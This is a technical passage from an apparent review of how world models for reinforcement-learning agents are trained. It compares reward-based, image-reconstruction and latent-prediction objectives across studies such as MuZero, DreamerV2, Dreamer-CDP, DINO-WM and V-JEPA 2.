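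The simulation could also omit something essential. When Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the randomness of M's predictions almost to zero, the simulated monsters stopped shooting fireballs. The controller survived for 2,086 of a possible 2,100 steps in the simulation but only 193 in the real game, where random actions achieved 210. M could represent fireballs, but the restricted sampling never produced one. A simulation without fireballs can still match most frames of the game, even though fireballs are the only thing the agent has to learn to avoid.

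Ha and Schmidhuber suggested training V together with a version of M that predicts rewards, so that V would concentrate on relevant parts of the image. They thought engineers might then have to retrain V for each new task. They did not test either effect. Recent work on Dreamer, a family of agents whose world models usually learn by reconstructing images, raises the same complaint about irrelevant detail. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) gives it as a reason for replacing that reconstruction with prediction in latent space.

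Random driving covers enough of a simple racetrack to train the model, but in a harder environment an agent may reach some places only after learning to act well. For those cases, they also proposed alternating between acting, recording new observations and retraining the model. The goal would then influence what the encoder learned by changing where the agent went, even if no reward gradient reached the encoder.

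### Which differences a reward makes necessary

Ha and Schmidhuber hoped that predicting rewards would lead an encoder to focus on relevant details. In *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked out which details such an encoder would have to keep under ideal conditions. They used bisimulation, a formal definition of when two observations are equivalent for a given purpose.

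In a deterministic environment, an observation o and an action a always lead to the same next observation, f(o, a). Suppose the system must predict a signal p(o), such as the reward. Two observations are bisimilar if they have the same value of p and taking the same action from each always leads to observations that are also bisimilar. This means that any sequence of actions produces the same signals from both.

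To find all the bisimilar pairs, start with the pairs that differ:

R₁ = all pairs (o, o′) with p(o) ≠ p(o′)

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ plus every pair for which some action a leads to a pair (f(o, a), f(o′, a)) already in Rₙ

With a finite number of possible observations, the list eventually stops growing. The pairs never added to it form the largest bisimulation, written B*.

Yu and colleagues applied this definition to a JEPA with an extra output. An encoder E turns each observation into a latent. A transition model T predicts the next latent from the present one and the action, and a small network P estimates the signal from the latent. All three train together on the loss

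L = ‖T(E(oₜ), aₜ) − E(oₜ₊₁)‖² + c·Lₚ

where Lₚ is the error in estimating the signal and c sets its weight. The theorem assumes perfect training, meaning that T(E(o), a) = E(f(o, a)) and P(E(o)) = p(o) for every observation and action. It then guarantees that

if o and o′ are not bisimilar under B*, E(o) ≠ E(o′)

If o and o′ had the same latent, P would estimate the same signal for both, and T would predict the same next latent for both after any action. The network would therefore predict the same signals for both after any sequence of actions. But if o and o′ are not bisimilar, some sequence of actions produces different signals. A perfectly trained network would have to predict that difference, so it must give o and o′ different latents.

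### Nine clusters from a reward with two values

To test the theorem, Yu and colleagues made images containing zero to eight objects. Each episode uses one shape and one colour for all the objects. Each action adds or removes one object, and the objects' positions then change at random. The reward is 1 when there are exactly four objects and 0 otherwise.

Such a reward produces nine bisimulation classes, one for each count, even though it divides the images themselves into only two groups, rewarded and unrewarded. For example, a picture of one object and a picture of six are both unrewarded. After three additions, the first has four objects and is rewarded, while the second has reached the maximum of eight and is not. By the theorem, the two original pictures must therefore have different latents. The same reasoning separates every pair of different counts, and two images with the same count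 never lead to different rewards.

Yu and colleagues gathered training data with random actions. To see what the encoder had kept, they trained a decoder to reconstruct the images from the latents. They stopped the decoder's gradient before the encoder so that training the decoder would not affect the encoder.

| Signals that trained the encoder | Arrangement of the latents | What the decoder recovered |
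|---|---|---|
| Reward and latent prediction | Nine clusters, one per count | No shape, colour or position |
| Reward alone | Coarse groups, roughly 0–2, 3–5 and 6–8 | No shape, colour or position |
| Latent prediction alone | One compact cluster | Not reported |
| A random function of the image, with latent prediction | Separate images, but not by count | Position, with some colour and shape |

Reward and latent prediction together are more informative than either alone because they distinguish different counts. Reward separates four objects from every other count. Latent prediction then separates the lower counts by their distance from the reward, since three objects need one addition to reach it and two objects need two. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward with 256 random weighted sums of the pixels, almost any two images had different signals, so the encoder had to keep far more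 of each picture.

Prediction kept the slow variable in the two-variable example but did not keep colour and shape here, even though they never change within an episode and are easy to predict except after an empty image. The example constrained the variance of the code, and this experiment had no equivalent constraint. An encoder can therefore assign every colour the same latent without increasing either loss. When nothing forces the latents to spread out, latent prediction doesn't favour slow features over fast ones, and a constant output minimises its loss.

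For the same reason, the collapse of latent prediction alone is not a verdict on JEPAs in general. Researchers have long added protections against it. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) traces the problem back to slow feature analysis, a method from 2002 that prevented collapse through spectral constraints. Current JEPAs often stop the gradient on the target side of the loss, which *Social-JEPA* (2026) writes as

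‖P(z_context) − sg(z_target)‖²

where sg marks the latent that this loss cannot change directly. According to *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026), this asymmetry, often achieved by updating a separate target encoder slowly, is central to preventing collapse. Yu and colleagues left these protections out. Their experiment shows that a reward can replace them, but doesn't compare the encoder with a well-protected JEPA trained without reward.

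The theorem also guarantees only that the encoder won't merge observations that differ in the relevant sense, not that it will merge equivalent ones. During training, compact clusters sometimes spread into large blobs, and Yu and colleagues took their plots when the clusters were tightest. They used an unusually deep encoder of 69 layers to encourage merging within each class. The theorem doesn't set a minimum distance between latents either, so it would still hold if two observations had latents too similar for a policy to distinguish easily.

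The experiment also differs from the theorem's conditions in other ways. The objects' positions change at random, so the counts change deterministically but the images do not. The reward-only network failed to train at the original learning rate, so Yu and colleagues lowered the rate for that run. The coarse grouping might therefore reflect both how well this network trained and what reward teaches. A perfectly trained reward-only network would need only two distinct outputs, and its loss would not require nine clusters.

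The experiment is still strong evidence for the encoding claim, because changing the losses changed the representation drastically. It provides less evidence about repair. If engineers froze the nine-cluster encoder and then introduced a reward for blue objects, a new policy would probably have little useful information, because the decoder could not recover colour. Ha and Schmidhuber expected this loss of reusability, which would be even worse with the collapsed encoder.

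The theorem concerns only the finished network, so its guarantee would also apply if engineers trained on prediction first and added the reward later, as long as the encoder could still change and both losses reached zero. Yu and colleagues didn't try this schedule, and a collapsed encoder may be hard to retrain. Still, their result doesn't support the idea that an encoder must be trained on its goal early to preserve the right distinctions.

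Bisimulation can also filter a visual encoder's features after the encoder has been trained. Toso and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Invariant Visual Representations for Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models*, trained a second encoder on top of a frozen one to suppress slow features irrelevant to control. Its latents were up to ten times smaller than those of DINO-WM, a planner built on general visual features, and more robust to slow distractions. Such a filter can only remove detail from the frozen representation.

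### Wear and dirt in a jet engine

*Reward, or the Observation Stream?*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, compares the two objectives on a problem where each keeps different useful information. Its simulator, TurboSens, models a turbofan, the type of jet engine used on most airliners. The engine's hidden state consists of wear, which builds up slowly, and fouling, a layer of dust and deposits that obscures the effects of wear on the sensors. The agent removes the fouling from time to time through maintenance. It receives only noisy sensor readings, which also vary with the operating conditions. The simulator records the true wear and fouling, so researchers can probe an encoder for both.

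Estimating an engine's health is difficult even without having to choose any maintenance. *A Machine Learning Framework for Turbofan Health Estimation via Inverse Problem Formulation* (2026) uses ten health indicators for the parts of an engine, each with its own pattern of decline, and simulates slow, normal and fast degradation. Sensor readings depend on both the engine's health and how it is running, so an estimator has to infer the health from readings that mix the two.

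In TurboSens, an encoder trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm) tracked fouling, which the policy has to respond to, but discarded wear. An encoder pretrained with JEPA recovered wear better but was insensitive to fouling. When the JEPA encoder was then frozen and PPO trained a policy on top, the combination matched the simulator's default reward under end-to-end PPO, where reward trains the encoder and policy together. It also recovered wear better. The published abstract contains no numbers, so the size of these differences and the variation between runs are unknown.

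The JEPA result fits the experiment with three dots, where the slowest feature crowded out the others. Wear drifts, while fouling accumulates and then drops when the agent cleans the engine. Still, fouling should be fairly predictable for a model that knows when cleaning takes place, unlike the dice, which are pure noise. Levy's argument gives a further reason to encode fouling, because it affects every sensor it obscures. The JEPA's insensitivity to it may come from the choice of inputs, how far ahead the JEPA predicts or the protection against collapse, any of which could favour the slower variable.

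PPO's loss of information about wear is easier to understand. If the best maintenance decision under the default reward depends almost entirely on how dirty the engine is now, information about wear does little to improve the policy. An airline would still want that information to decide when to replace a part. If a new reward were given for timely replacement, information about wear would become essential, and a frozen PPO encoder would be a poor starting point.

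TurboSens recommends training on prediction and reward one after the other, while Yu and colleagues found that training on them together gave the richest representation. These results are compatible because prediction alone left Yu and colleagues with an encoder whose output was constant, while the JEPA in TurboSens learned something that PPO could use. The studies also used different measures, and clusters in a plot don't directly measure how well an agent acts.

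*From Offline Trajectories to Online Adaptation*, by Campese and Moschitti, gives further evidence for freezing. They pretrained a JEPA encoder on recorded play from Pokémon Red, using both the screen and the game's internal memory, then froze it and trained a policy with PPO. On 48 starting positions not used in training, the agent with the frozen encoder earned two to eight times as much reward as several alternatives, including one in which PPO fine-tuned the whole encoder. Fine-tuning may have adapted the encoder too closely to the training positions or damaged what it had learned in pretraining. But the game's memory can contain facts that are hard to extract from pixels, so freezing may be safer here than in a system that has only a camera.

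### How a policy might manage without seeing the dirt

The jet-engine result is puzzling at first, because a policy that has to respond to fouling should perform poorly when it relies on a frozen encoder that discards information about fouling.

Perhaps the encoder keeps a trace of fouling that a simple probe misses but that PPO can train a policy to use. The policy only has to decide whether to clean the engine, so a rough signal that separates very dirty engines from the rest could support nearly the same decisions as a measurement of how thick the deposits are.

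The policy might also infer how dirty the engine is from its own past actions. If deposits build up at a steady rate and the best time to clean is after every twentieth flight, an agent that remembers its last cleaning can count flights without observing the engine. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related maintenance problem, in which a machine's hidden wear depends on how long the agent has run it and when it made repairs. The observation shows only whether the machine is healthy or degraded, but the history of actions gives more information about the wear. This explanation would apply to TurboSens only if the policy had a memory or the encoder's input included past actions.

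The default reward might also be almost as high for a fixed cleaning schedule as for one based on the true amount of fouling. End-to-end PPO could then track the dirt closely and gain little from it. If a worn engine loses more performance when it is dirty, an agent with a better estimate of wear could choose a better cleaning interval, which might partly offset its poorer estimate of the deposits.

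Further experiments could distinguish between these explanations. A researcher could probe the policy's layers for fouling, to see whether the policy recovers a trace of it from the frozen latents. Removing any record of past actions would test whether the policy counts flights. The simulator could also deposit dirt in sudden, irregular bursts, as a sandstorm would, and penalise late cleaning heavily. An agent that depends on a regular schedule should then fall behind end-to-end PPO, while one that can still detect fouling through the frozen encoder should keep up.

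## Game-playing agents whose models learn from reward, from images or from both

A frame of a video game has thousands of pixels, and most of them have no effect on the score. The MuZero and Dreamer families of agents both learn world models from such images. MuZero trains its model only to predict reward, value and policy, while Dreamer also trains its model to reconstruct the images. Researchers have tested which training signals Dreamer's encoder needs by stopping the gradient from one signal at a time.

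### MuZero's loss

MuZero plays Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without access to their rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three networks. An encoder turns recent observations into a latent. A dynamics network computes the next latent and the reward from a latent and a possible action. A prediction network estimates the policy and the value from any latent.

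Before each move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search inside this model. The search starts from the latent of the current position, applies an action, and continues from the latent that the dynamics network returns. It spends most of its simulations on actions with a high estimated value or a high probability under the policy network. MuZero then chooses its move according to how often the search selected each action. It runs 800 simulations per move in the board games and 50 in Atari.

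For training, the model starts from a recorded position and runs forward for K = 5 steps, using the actions that the agent actually took. The loss is

L = Σₖ [ℓ(rₜ₊ₖ, r̂ₖ) + ℓ(Gₜ₊ₖ, v̂ₖ) + ℓ(πₜ₊ₖ, p̂ₖ)] + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs from k = 0 to K, hats mark the model's predictions, and ℓ measures the error of each prediction. The target r is the reward the agent received. The target π is the share of the search's visits that went to each action, so the policy network learns to imitate the search. The last term keeps the weights θ small. The value target G adds up the next n rewards and then uses the search's own estimate, ν, for everything after them:

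Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ

The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In board games, G is simply the final result.

All three networks train together, and the encoder's gradients come only from this joint training and the weight penalty. No loss term compares a latent with an image, or with the latent of the next observation as in the JEPA of Yu and colleagues. Schrittwieser and colleagues left the latents unconstrained in this way so that the agent could learn whatever internal rules led to the best planning.

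An agent can play extremely well without reconstructing its observations. In Go, MuZero slightly outperformed AlphaZero, which is given the rules. Its learned model also worked in much longer searches than those used in training, matching search with a perfect model at up to ten seconds per move, compared with about a tenth of a second in training. In Atari, its median score was about 20 times the human reference after 20 billion frames. The Atari scores are weaker evidence about the model, because extra search brought little benefit beyond about 100 simulations and the policy network played well even with a single simulation.

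### Two worlds with the same values

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a formal account of what a model like MuZero's has to get right. It rests on the Bellman update, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that may follow it:

(Tv)(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) v(s′)]

For each action a, the update adds the immediate reward r to the discounted value v of the next state s′, averaged over the possible next states according to their probabilities p. It then averages the results over the actions that the policy π might choose. The model supplies r and p. Two models are value-equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

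A small example shows how much this definition allows. A robot stands at a junction. In world A, the left corridor leads to a kitchen and the right one to a pantry. World B has the two rooms the other way round and is otherwise identical, and the robot earns nothing at the junction itself. If the robot turns left with probability q, the updates for the junction are

world A: γ[q·v(kitchen) + (1 − q)·v(pantry)]

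world B: γ[(1 − q)·v(kitchen) + q·v(pantry)]

and the difference between them is

γ(2q − 1)[v(kitchen) − v(pantry)]

If the robot's goal is to find food and each room contains one apple, the rooms have the same value, the difference is zero for every q, and the two worlds are value-equivalent. An encoder trained for this goal could assign both rooms the same latent without hurting performance. If the goal is instead to recharge and only the kitchen has a socket, the kitchen has a value of 1 and the pantry 0. With γ = 0.9, always turning left then has a value of 0.9 in world A and 0 in world B. A robot in world A that planned with a model of world B would always walk away from the socket.

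The difference is also zero when q = ½, whatever the rooms are worth. A model that swaps the rooms can therefore perfectly evaluate a robot that chooses by coin toss, even when the goal is to recharge. The swap affects the values only once the policy changes.

Adding policies or value functions to the sets that define value equivalence rules out more models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that a small model may be enough for a restricted set, even if it could never generate realistic observations. Value equivalence is therefore attractive when the goal is fixed, but a goal added later may depend on value functions outside the original set, for which the definition provides no guarantee.

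### MuZero and unfamiliar policies

Training might not produce a value-equivalent model even for the original goal. *Proper Value Equivalence*, a 2021 follow-up by Grimm and others, showed that a simplified version of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the model's error in a long-run form of value equivalence, so bringing the loss to zero would bring that error to zero too. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues measured how close trained agents come to value equivalence. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on the spacecraft game Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout.

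From a given state, He and colleagues ran the same sequence of actions in the real game and in MuZero's model. They added up the discounted rewards in each and averaged the difference over the sequences that a policy would choose. The size of that average is the model's error in evaluating the policy. They expected the error to be smallest for MuZero's own policy, because that policy had collected the training data.

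MuZero's learned model was generally not accurate enough to evaluate policies, and it became less accurate the further a policy departed from the one that had collected the data. This limits how much planning can improve on what the agent already does. MuZero partly avoids the problem because its policy network directs the search towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. Agents scored substantially higher with search than without it, but Jinke He and colleagues suspect that the model's main contribution may be a richer representation for the policy and value networks.

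He et al. changed the policy but not the reward. A new goal usually requires changing both, so it would be a harder test, and the recharging robot shows how badly a model could fail it. But their result doesn't prove that reconstructing images would have helped, because a model that does this also learns from the data its policy collects and could be just as wrong about actions the agent has never tried.

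### Dreamer's loss

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, introduced DreamerV2, which reached human-level scores on Atari using a single graphics processor. Like Ha and Schmidhuber's agent, DreamerV2 keeps a running summary of the past, h, and encodes each image x as a latent, z. The latent consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. The model estimates it twice. The distribution q uses both the summary and the current image, while p uses only the summary and so has to predict the latent before the image arrives. The loss is

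L = Σₜ [−ln p(xₜ|hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ|hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(γₜ|hₜ, zₜ) + β·KL(q(zₜ|hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ|hₜ))]

The first term is the error in reconstructing the image, and the second is the error in predicting the reward. The third is the error in predicting the discount factor, which drops to zero when an episode ends, so this term trains the model to predict endings. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It trains p to predict the latent and discourages the encoder from recording details that could not be predicted from the summary. Hafner and colleagues set β to 0.1 for Atari and applied this term more strongly to p than to the encoder, because it would otherwise pull the encoder toward p's poor predictions early in training.

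DreamerV2 learns its policy and value function from 15-step sequences generated by its world model. Gradients from the policy and value networks never reach the encoder, whereas in MuZero they help train it. The only goal-related gradients that reach DreamerV2's encoder come from predicting immediate reward and the end of the episode.

The reward gradient is also small compared with the image gradient. DreamerV2 works with greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels, and its loss adds up half the squared error for every pixel and half the squared error for the reward. An error of 1 in the reward therefore adds as much to the loss as an error of 1 in a single pixel out of 4,096. A tiny object has equally little influence on the image term. DreamerV2 did especially badly at Video Pinball, and Hafner and colleagues suspect this was because the ball occupies only one pixel.

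### What happens without each gradient

Hafner and colleagues tested which signal the encoder depended on by stopping either the image gradients or the reward gradients before they reached the latents and the summary. The predictors kept learning, so the agent could still estimate rewards and train its policy on them. They compared each version with the full agent on 55 Atari games and counted scores within 5% of each other as ties.

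| Gradients stopped | Games improved | Games worsened | Ties | Median score (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 1.64 |
| Reward | 15 | 22 | 18 | 1.68 |
| Image | 3 | 51 | 1 | 0.04 |

Without image gradients the agent was close to useless. Reward gradients made little difference overall. Removing them improved scores on 15 games and lowered them on 22, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The mean score fell from 11.33 to 6.18, but a few games with weak human reference scores dominate the mean. The 11.33 may also be a copying error, since Hafner and colleagues give the same mean for a later version of the agent whose other scores all differ. They suggest that the 15 games improved because a representation less tied to past rewards generalises better to new situations.

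DreamerV2's results without image gradients don't rule out training a good encoder on goal-related signals. With those gradients stopped, the encoder had little to learn from except immediate reward, which is zero most of the time in many games. The Kullback–Leibler term didn't help, because it is lowest when the latents carry no information. MuZero has no image gradients either, yet after 200 million frames a version that reuses old recordings achieved a median score of 7.31, compared with 2.15 for the final DreamerV2. The comparison is loose, because MuZero used about eight times as much computing time and was tested without the random repetition of actions used in DreamerV2's games. Still, it suggests that value and policy provide much of the training signal that immediate reward lacks.

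*MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) tested this by stopping the reconstruction gradients in DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2. Its encoder learned instead to predict reward, the end of the episode, value and the action the agent had just taken. On 20 simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, MuDreamer averaged 784.7 points and DreamerV3 averaged 739.6. Without the value and action predictions, MuDreamer's average fell to 505.4. Restoring value prediction alone raised it to 648.0, and restoring action prediction alone raised it to 628.8. Unlike immediate reward, value can distinguish two states long before either one yields a reward. However, action prediction helped nearly as much, and it is not a goal-related signal.

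### Latent prediction in place of images

Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, replaced DreamerV3's reconstruction with a JEPA-style prediction. From the summary of the past, a predictor estimates the encoder's output for the next image, written û, and training brings it into line with the actual output, u:

L = −cos(sg(uₜ₊₁), ûₜ₊₁)

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, and sg stops the gradient on the target. The agent keeps Dreamer's other losses. Hauri and Zenke tested it on Crafter, a simplified Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. The score gives extra weight to rare achievements, so reaching a new one in 1% of episodes adds more to the score than raising the success rate on a familiar one from 90% to 100%.

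| Signals that trained the encoder, besides Dreamer's internal losses | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| Images and reward (DreamerV3) | 14.5 ± 1.6% |
| Latent prediction and reward (Dreamer-CDP) | 16.2 ± 2.1% |
| Latent prediction without reward gradients | 12.7 ± 1.6% |
| Reward without images or latent prediction | 3.2 ± 1.2% |
| Value, action and reward (MuDreamer) | 7.3 ± 2.6% |

The version trained on reward without images or latent prediction is equivalent to DreamerV3 without its reconstruction loss. Its collapse to 3.2% confirms for DreamerV3 the result of the image test on DreamerV2, which used a very different game. Dreamer-CDP's high score also shows that another dense predictive signal can replace pixels, although DreamerV3 still collected more total reward, 11.7 compared with 9.8.

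Reward gradients added 3.5 percentage points to Dreamer-CDP's score. If both versions had seven runs, as in the main comparison, that is about 3.5 standard errors and unlikely to be chance. The contribution looks more reliable here than in DreamerV2, perhaps because reconstruction makes an encoder keep most of the image, whereas latent prediction lets it drop details that reward can restore. Yu and colleagues' counting experiment fits this explanation, since its encoder needed both signals to separate all nine counts. But Dreamer-CDP was tested on Crafter and DreamerV2 on Atari, which differ in many ways, so these two studies can't show whether the game or the type of prediction made the difference.

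Neither study removed the goal from training. Even with the reward gradients stopped, the goal affected where the agent went and therefore which images the encoder saw, as Ha and Schmidhuber had anticipated. A gradient test doesn't measure this indirect influence.

### Moving backgrounds

In most of these games the background is simple or stays the same, so reconstructing it takes little capacity. Burchi and Timofte made the problem harder by replacing the backgrounds of the 20 control tasks with driving videos, using different videos for training and testing. Their reimplementation of DreamerV3 averaged 83.6 points, not far above the 47.9 from random actions, while MuDreamer averaged 517.0. In a task where the agent has to catch a ball in a cup, MuDreamer scored 904.5 and DreamerV3 scored 27.9.

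Burchi and Timofte also reconstructed images from both agents' latents. DreamerV3's images showed the background in detail but often left out the body the agent was supposed to control. MuDreamer's images showed the body against a blurred or plain background.

A calculation with DreamerV2's image loss shows how this can happen. Suppose a background covers 3,000 pixels, and encoding it reduces the error in each pixel from 0.1 to zero. The loss falls by ½ × 3,000 × 0.01 = 15. Encoding a ball of four pixels might reduce the error in each from 1 to zero, which would lower the loss by only 2. If the latent has room for only one of them, training will favour the background, even though the whole task depends on the ball.

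Researchers had recognised this weakness by 2020, when a group led by Amy Zhang proposed learning representations for control with a bisimulation objective instead of reconstruction. *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) keeps DreamerV3's reconstruction but restricts it to part of the image. The agent divides each image into an 8 by 8 grid and uses its previous latent to give every square a weight. It dims the squares with low weights before encoding the image, and reconstructs only this filtered version. One extra loss keeps the total weight low. Another trains the agent to infer its last action from the change between frames, which prevents it from dimming its own body.

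Over six control tasks with distracting backgrounds, TaskSense averaged 490.2 points and DreamerV3 averaged 397.0. With plain backgrounds, TaskSense averaged 708.4 and DreamerV3 averaged 777.3. Islam and Huber describe the plain-background results as a match, but TaskSense scored far lower than DreamerV3 on one task, making a two-legged figure run (474.0 compared with 723.9). Filtering can evidently remove useful information when there are no distractions.

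TaskSense also chooses what to keep by predicting actions rather than reward. Islam and Huber acknowledge that what reveals the agent's actions may differ from what determines its long-term reward. If the stationary dot in the three-dot experiment had marked a destination, for example, the model trained to infer actions would have lost the goal. MuDreamer predicts value as well as actions, which should protect it from this failure. But Burchi and Timofte tested the removal of each prediction only with plain backgrounds, so it is unclear which one made MuDreamer robust to video backgrounds.

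DreamerV3 performed very differently in the two studies. On the six tasks that Islam and Huber used, it averaged about 123 in Burchi and Timofte's experiment, less than a third of the 397.0 in Islam and Huber's. The kind of distraction may be part of the reason. Islam and Huber chose a new background image at random for every step, expecting this to be harder than a continuous video. But Dreamer's loss penalises unpredictable information each time it enters the latent. When a scene persists from frame to frame, the summary can carry it forward, so encoding it adds less to the loss. A continuous video may therefore take up more of the model's capacity than random images do. The two studies also used different implementations, videos and lengths of training, any of which could matter.

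### A reward that reaches the model late

Training comes closer to model-first when the game's reward affects neither the data the agent collects nor the encoder. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, kept the reward out of both during pretraining and let it in afterwards. They compared 24 intrinsic rewards, mostly in agents based on DreamerV3. An agent generates intrinsic rewards for itself, for example when it reaches an unfamiliar state or when its predictions turn out wrong. During pretraining, only the intrinsic reward guided the agent's exploration. The game's reward trained a separate predictor and a separate policy, but Keller and colleagues stopped the gradients from both before they reached the world model. They call this policy's performance zero-shot because the agent has not yet gathered any experience by pursuing the task.

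The few-shot test kept the world model and the recorded experience but replaced the reward predictor, policy and value function with untrained ones. The world model stayed frozen for the first 5,000 updates. It was then unfrozen, which allowed reward gradients to change it, and the agent began to pursue the task.

In 25 control tasks where the agent received measurements of its body instead of images, many of the intrinsic rewards led to zero-shot scores equal to those of an agent trained on the task reward throughout. Keeping the reward out of the model did not lower these scores, presumably because the measurements already contained most of what a policy needed. Zero-shot agents did relatively worse in Craftax, a faster version of Crafter played from images. After 5 million steps of exploration, the best one achieved 51% of the return of the agent trained on the task.

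The few-shot test in Craftax went much better. The best agent had explored with a reward called Never Give Up, which multiplies novelty within the current episode by novelty over the agent's whole life. After 500,000 steps on the task, it scored 15.8. An agent trained from scratch scored 5.9 after the same number of steps and needed about 3.1 million to reach 15.8.

The zero-shot and few-shot results can't be subtracted from each other because the 51% is a share of another agent's return and 15.8 is a raw score. Even if they were on the same scale, the difference wouldn't measure the effect of reward gradients alone. When the few-shot phase began, the model started receiving reward gradients, but the agent also started collecting data about the task, and its new policy kept improving as that data came in. A researcher could separate these causes by rerunning the few-shot phase with the same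 data while still blocking the reward gradients from the model.

Keller and colleagues also varied how long a policy trained inside the frozen model before the agent returned to the game. In Craftax, increasing this from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the policy's initial performance but made the agent worse at adapting afterwards. Increasing it to 500,000 updates brought no further gain in initial performance and made adaptation much worse. They suggest that the model was accurate about familiar situations but poor on the steps needed to progress further, so longer training made the policy more committed to what the model had already learned. In a simpler walking task, more training in the model improved both initial performance and adaptation.

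### When to use each signal

Learning from images is safer than learning from reward when rewards are rare, experience is limited and most of the picture matters. It is also the natural choice when the goal may change, because an encoder that must keep enough information to reconstruct the whole scene is less likely to represent two different rooms, such as a kitchen and a pantry, as the same state. Latent prediction offers similar benefits without a decoder, and seems to gain more from added reward gradients than image reconstruction does.

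Goal-related signals work better when the goal is fixed and the important objects are small or surrounded by irrelevant movement. Immediate reward is usually too sparse to train an encoder by itself, so the agent should also predict value and probably its own actions. MuZero shows that such a model can work without any image loss if it has enough data and computing time and the agent only has to pursue goals covered in training.

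The number of goals also affects whether it is worth withholding the reward at first. Keller and colleagues' best Craftax agent used 5.5 million steps, including exploration, to reach a score that training on the task from the start reached in 3.1 million. But exploration has to happen only once, so if a second goal brought the same saving, the pretrained agent would need 6 million steps for both goals, compared with 6.2 million for two agents trained from the start.

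## Robot planners that receive a goal after their visual model is fixed

In Keller and colleagues' experiment, the game's reward eventually influenced the world model. For several recent robot planners, engineers instead train an encoder and a predictor on recordings without rewards, fix the weights of both, and only then specify a goal, usually as a picture of the desired result. A new goal requires a new picture but, in principle, no further training. The procedure follows LeCun's architecture closely, except that the picture takes the place of his cost module.

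### Planning towards a picture

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, built a planner of this kind around DINOv2, a vision network that other researchers had trained by self-supervision on a large collection of images. They kept DINOv2 frozen as the encoder E and trained a predictor P on recorded sequences of images and actions. To reach a goal, the planner works through these steps:

1. The encoder turns the current image and the goal image into latents, z₀ and z_g.
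2. The planner draws a set of random action sequences, each T actions long, from a bell-shaped distribution.
3. For each sequence, the predictor computes the latents that the actions would lead to, one action at a time: ẑₜ = P(ẑₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), starting from ẑ₀ = z₀.
4. The planner gives each sequence a cost, the squared distance between its final latent and the goal latent.
5. The planner moves the distribution towards the sequences with the lowest costs, draws a new set from it, and returns to step 3 for a fixed number of rounds.
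6. The robot carries out the first few actions of the resulting plan, takes a new image, and the planner starts again.

The cost in step 4 is

C(a₀, …, a_{T−1}) = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖²

Engineers call the search in steps 2 to 5 the cross-entropy method. One plan took 53 seconds on one graphics processor, with ten rounds of 100 sequences each. Replanning from a new image corrects some of the predictor's errors. In a task where a ball has to pass through a door, replanning along the way succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 74% for carrying out the whole first plan.

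### Results with three planners

Zhou and colleagues compared several frozen encoders, training a new predictor for each. They also trained two reinforcement learning agents, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, on the same recordings without reward, then planned with the models these agents learned. The table gives success rates on 50 pairs of starts and goals. In Reach, a jointed arm must match a given pose, and in Push-T, the agent must push a T-shaped block into position.

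| Source of the latents | Maze | Wall with a door | Reach | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, one latent per image patch | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| DINOv2, one latent per image | 96% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| R3M, trained on videos of people handling objects | 94% | 34% | 40% | 42% |
| ResNet-18, trained on the ImageNet collection | 98% | 12% | 6% | 20% |
| DreamerV3 without reward | 100% | 100% | 64% | 30% |
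| TD-MPC2 without reward | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All the frozen encoders worked well enough for the maze, but their results differed clearly on Push-T. The two DINOv2 versions use the same network with the same training, and differ only in whether the predictor receives a latent for each of 196 patches or one vector that summarises the image. The single vector apparently loses the spatial detail needed to push a block. The patch version keeps 75,264 numbers per image, about two-thirds as many as the image contains. An encoder trained without a goal is less likely to drop something important when it compresses so little.

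TD-MPC2 normally relies on reward to shape its latents, which probably explains why it failed completely. The comparison tested these two agents without a goal during training, so it can't show whether DINO-WM would beat them if they had one. Goals also influenced DINO-WM indirectly. Its Push-T recordings came from expert demonstrations replayed with added noise, so the predictor trained on many situations that occur on the way to a goal. Success rose from 8% with 200 recordings to 92% with 18,500, but fell to 34% when the blocks had shapes that were not in the training data.

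In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) applied the procedure to real robots. They trained an encoder of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, by hiding parts of each clip and predicting their latents from the rest. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video, which included the arm's movements but no rewards. Robot arms in two laboratories where the team had collected no data used this model to grasp unfamiliar objects and put them somewhere else. The team did supply pictures of intermediate stages as subgoals, which makes planning much easier than a single picture of the final result would.

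Although the encoder had no goal, Assran and colleagues also chose its training videos with some idea of how it would be used. They filtered their largest source to resemble four smaller datasets of human activity, which raised average accuracy on recognition tests by 1.4 percentage points.

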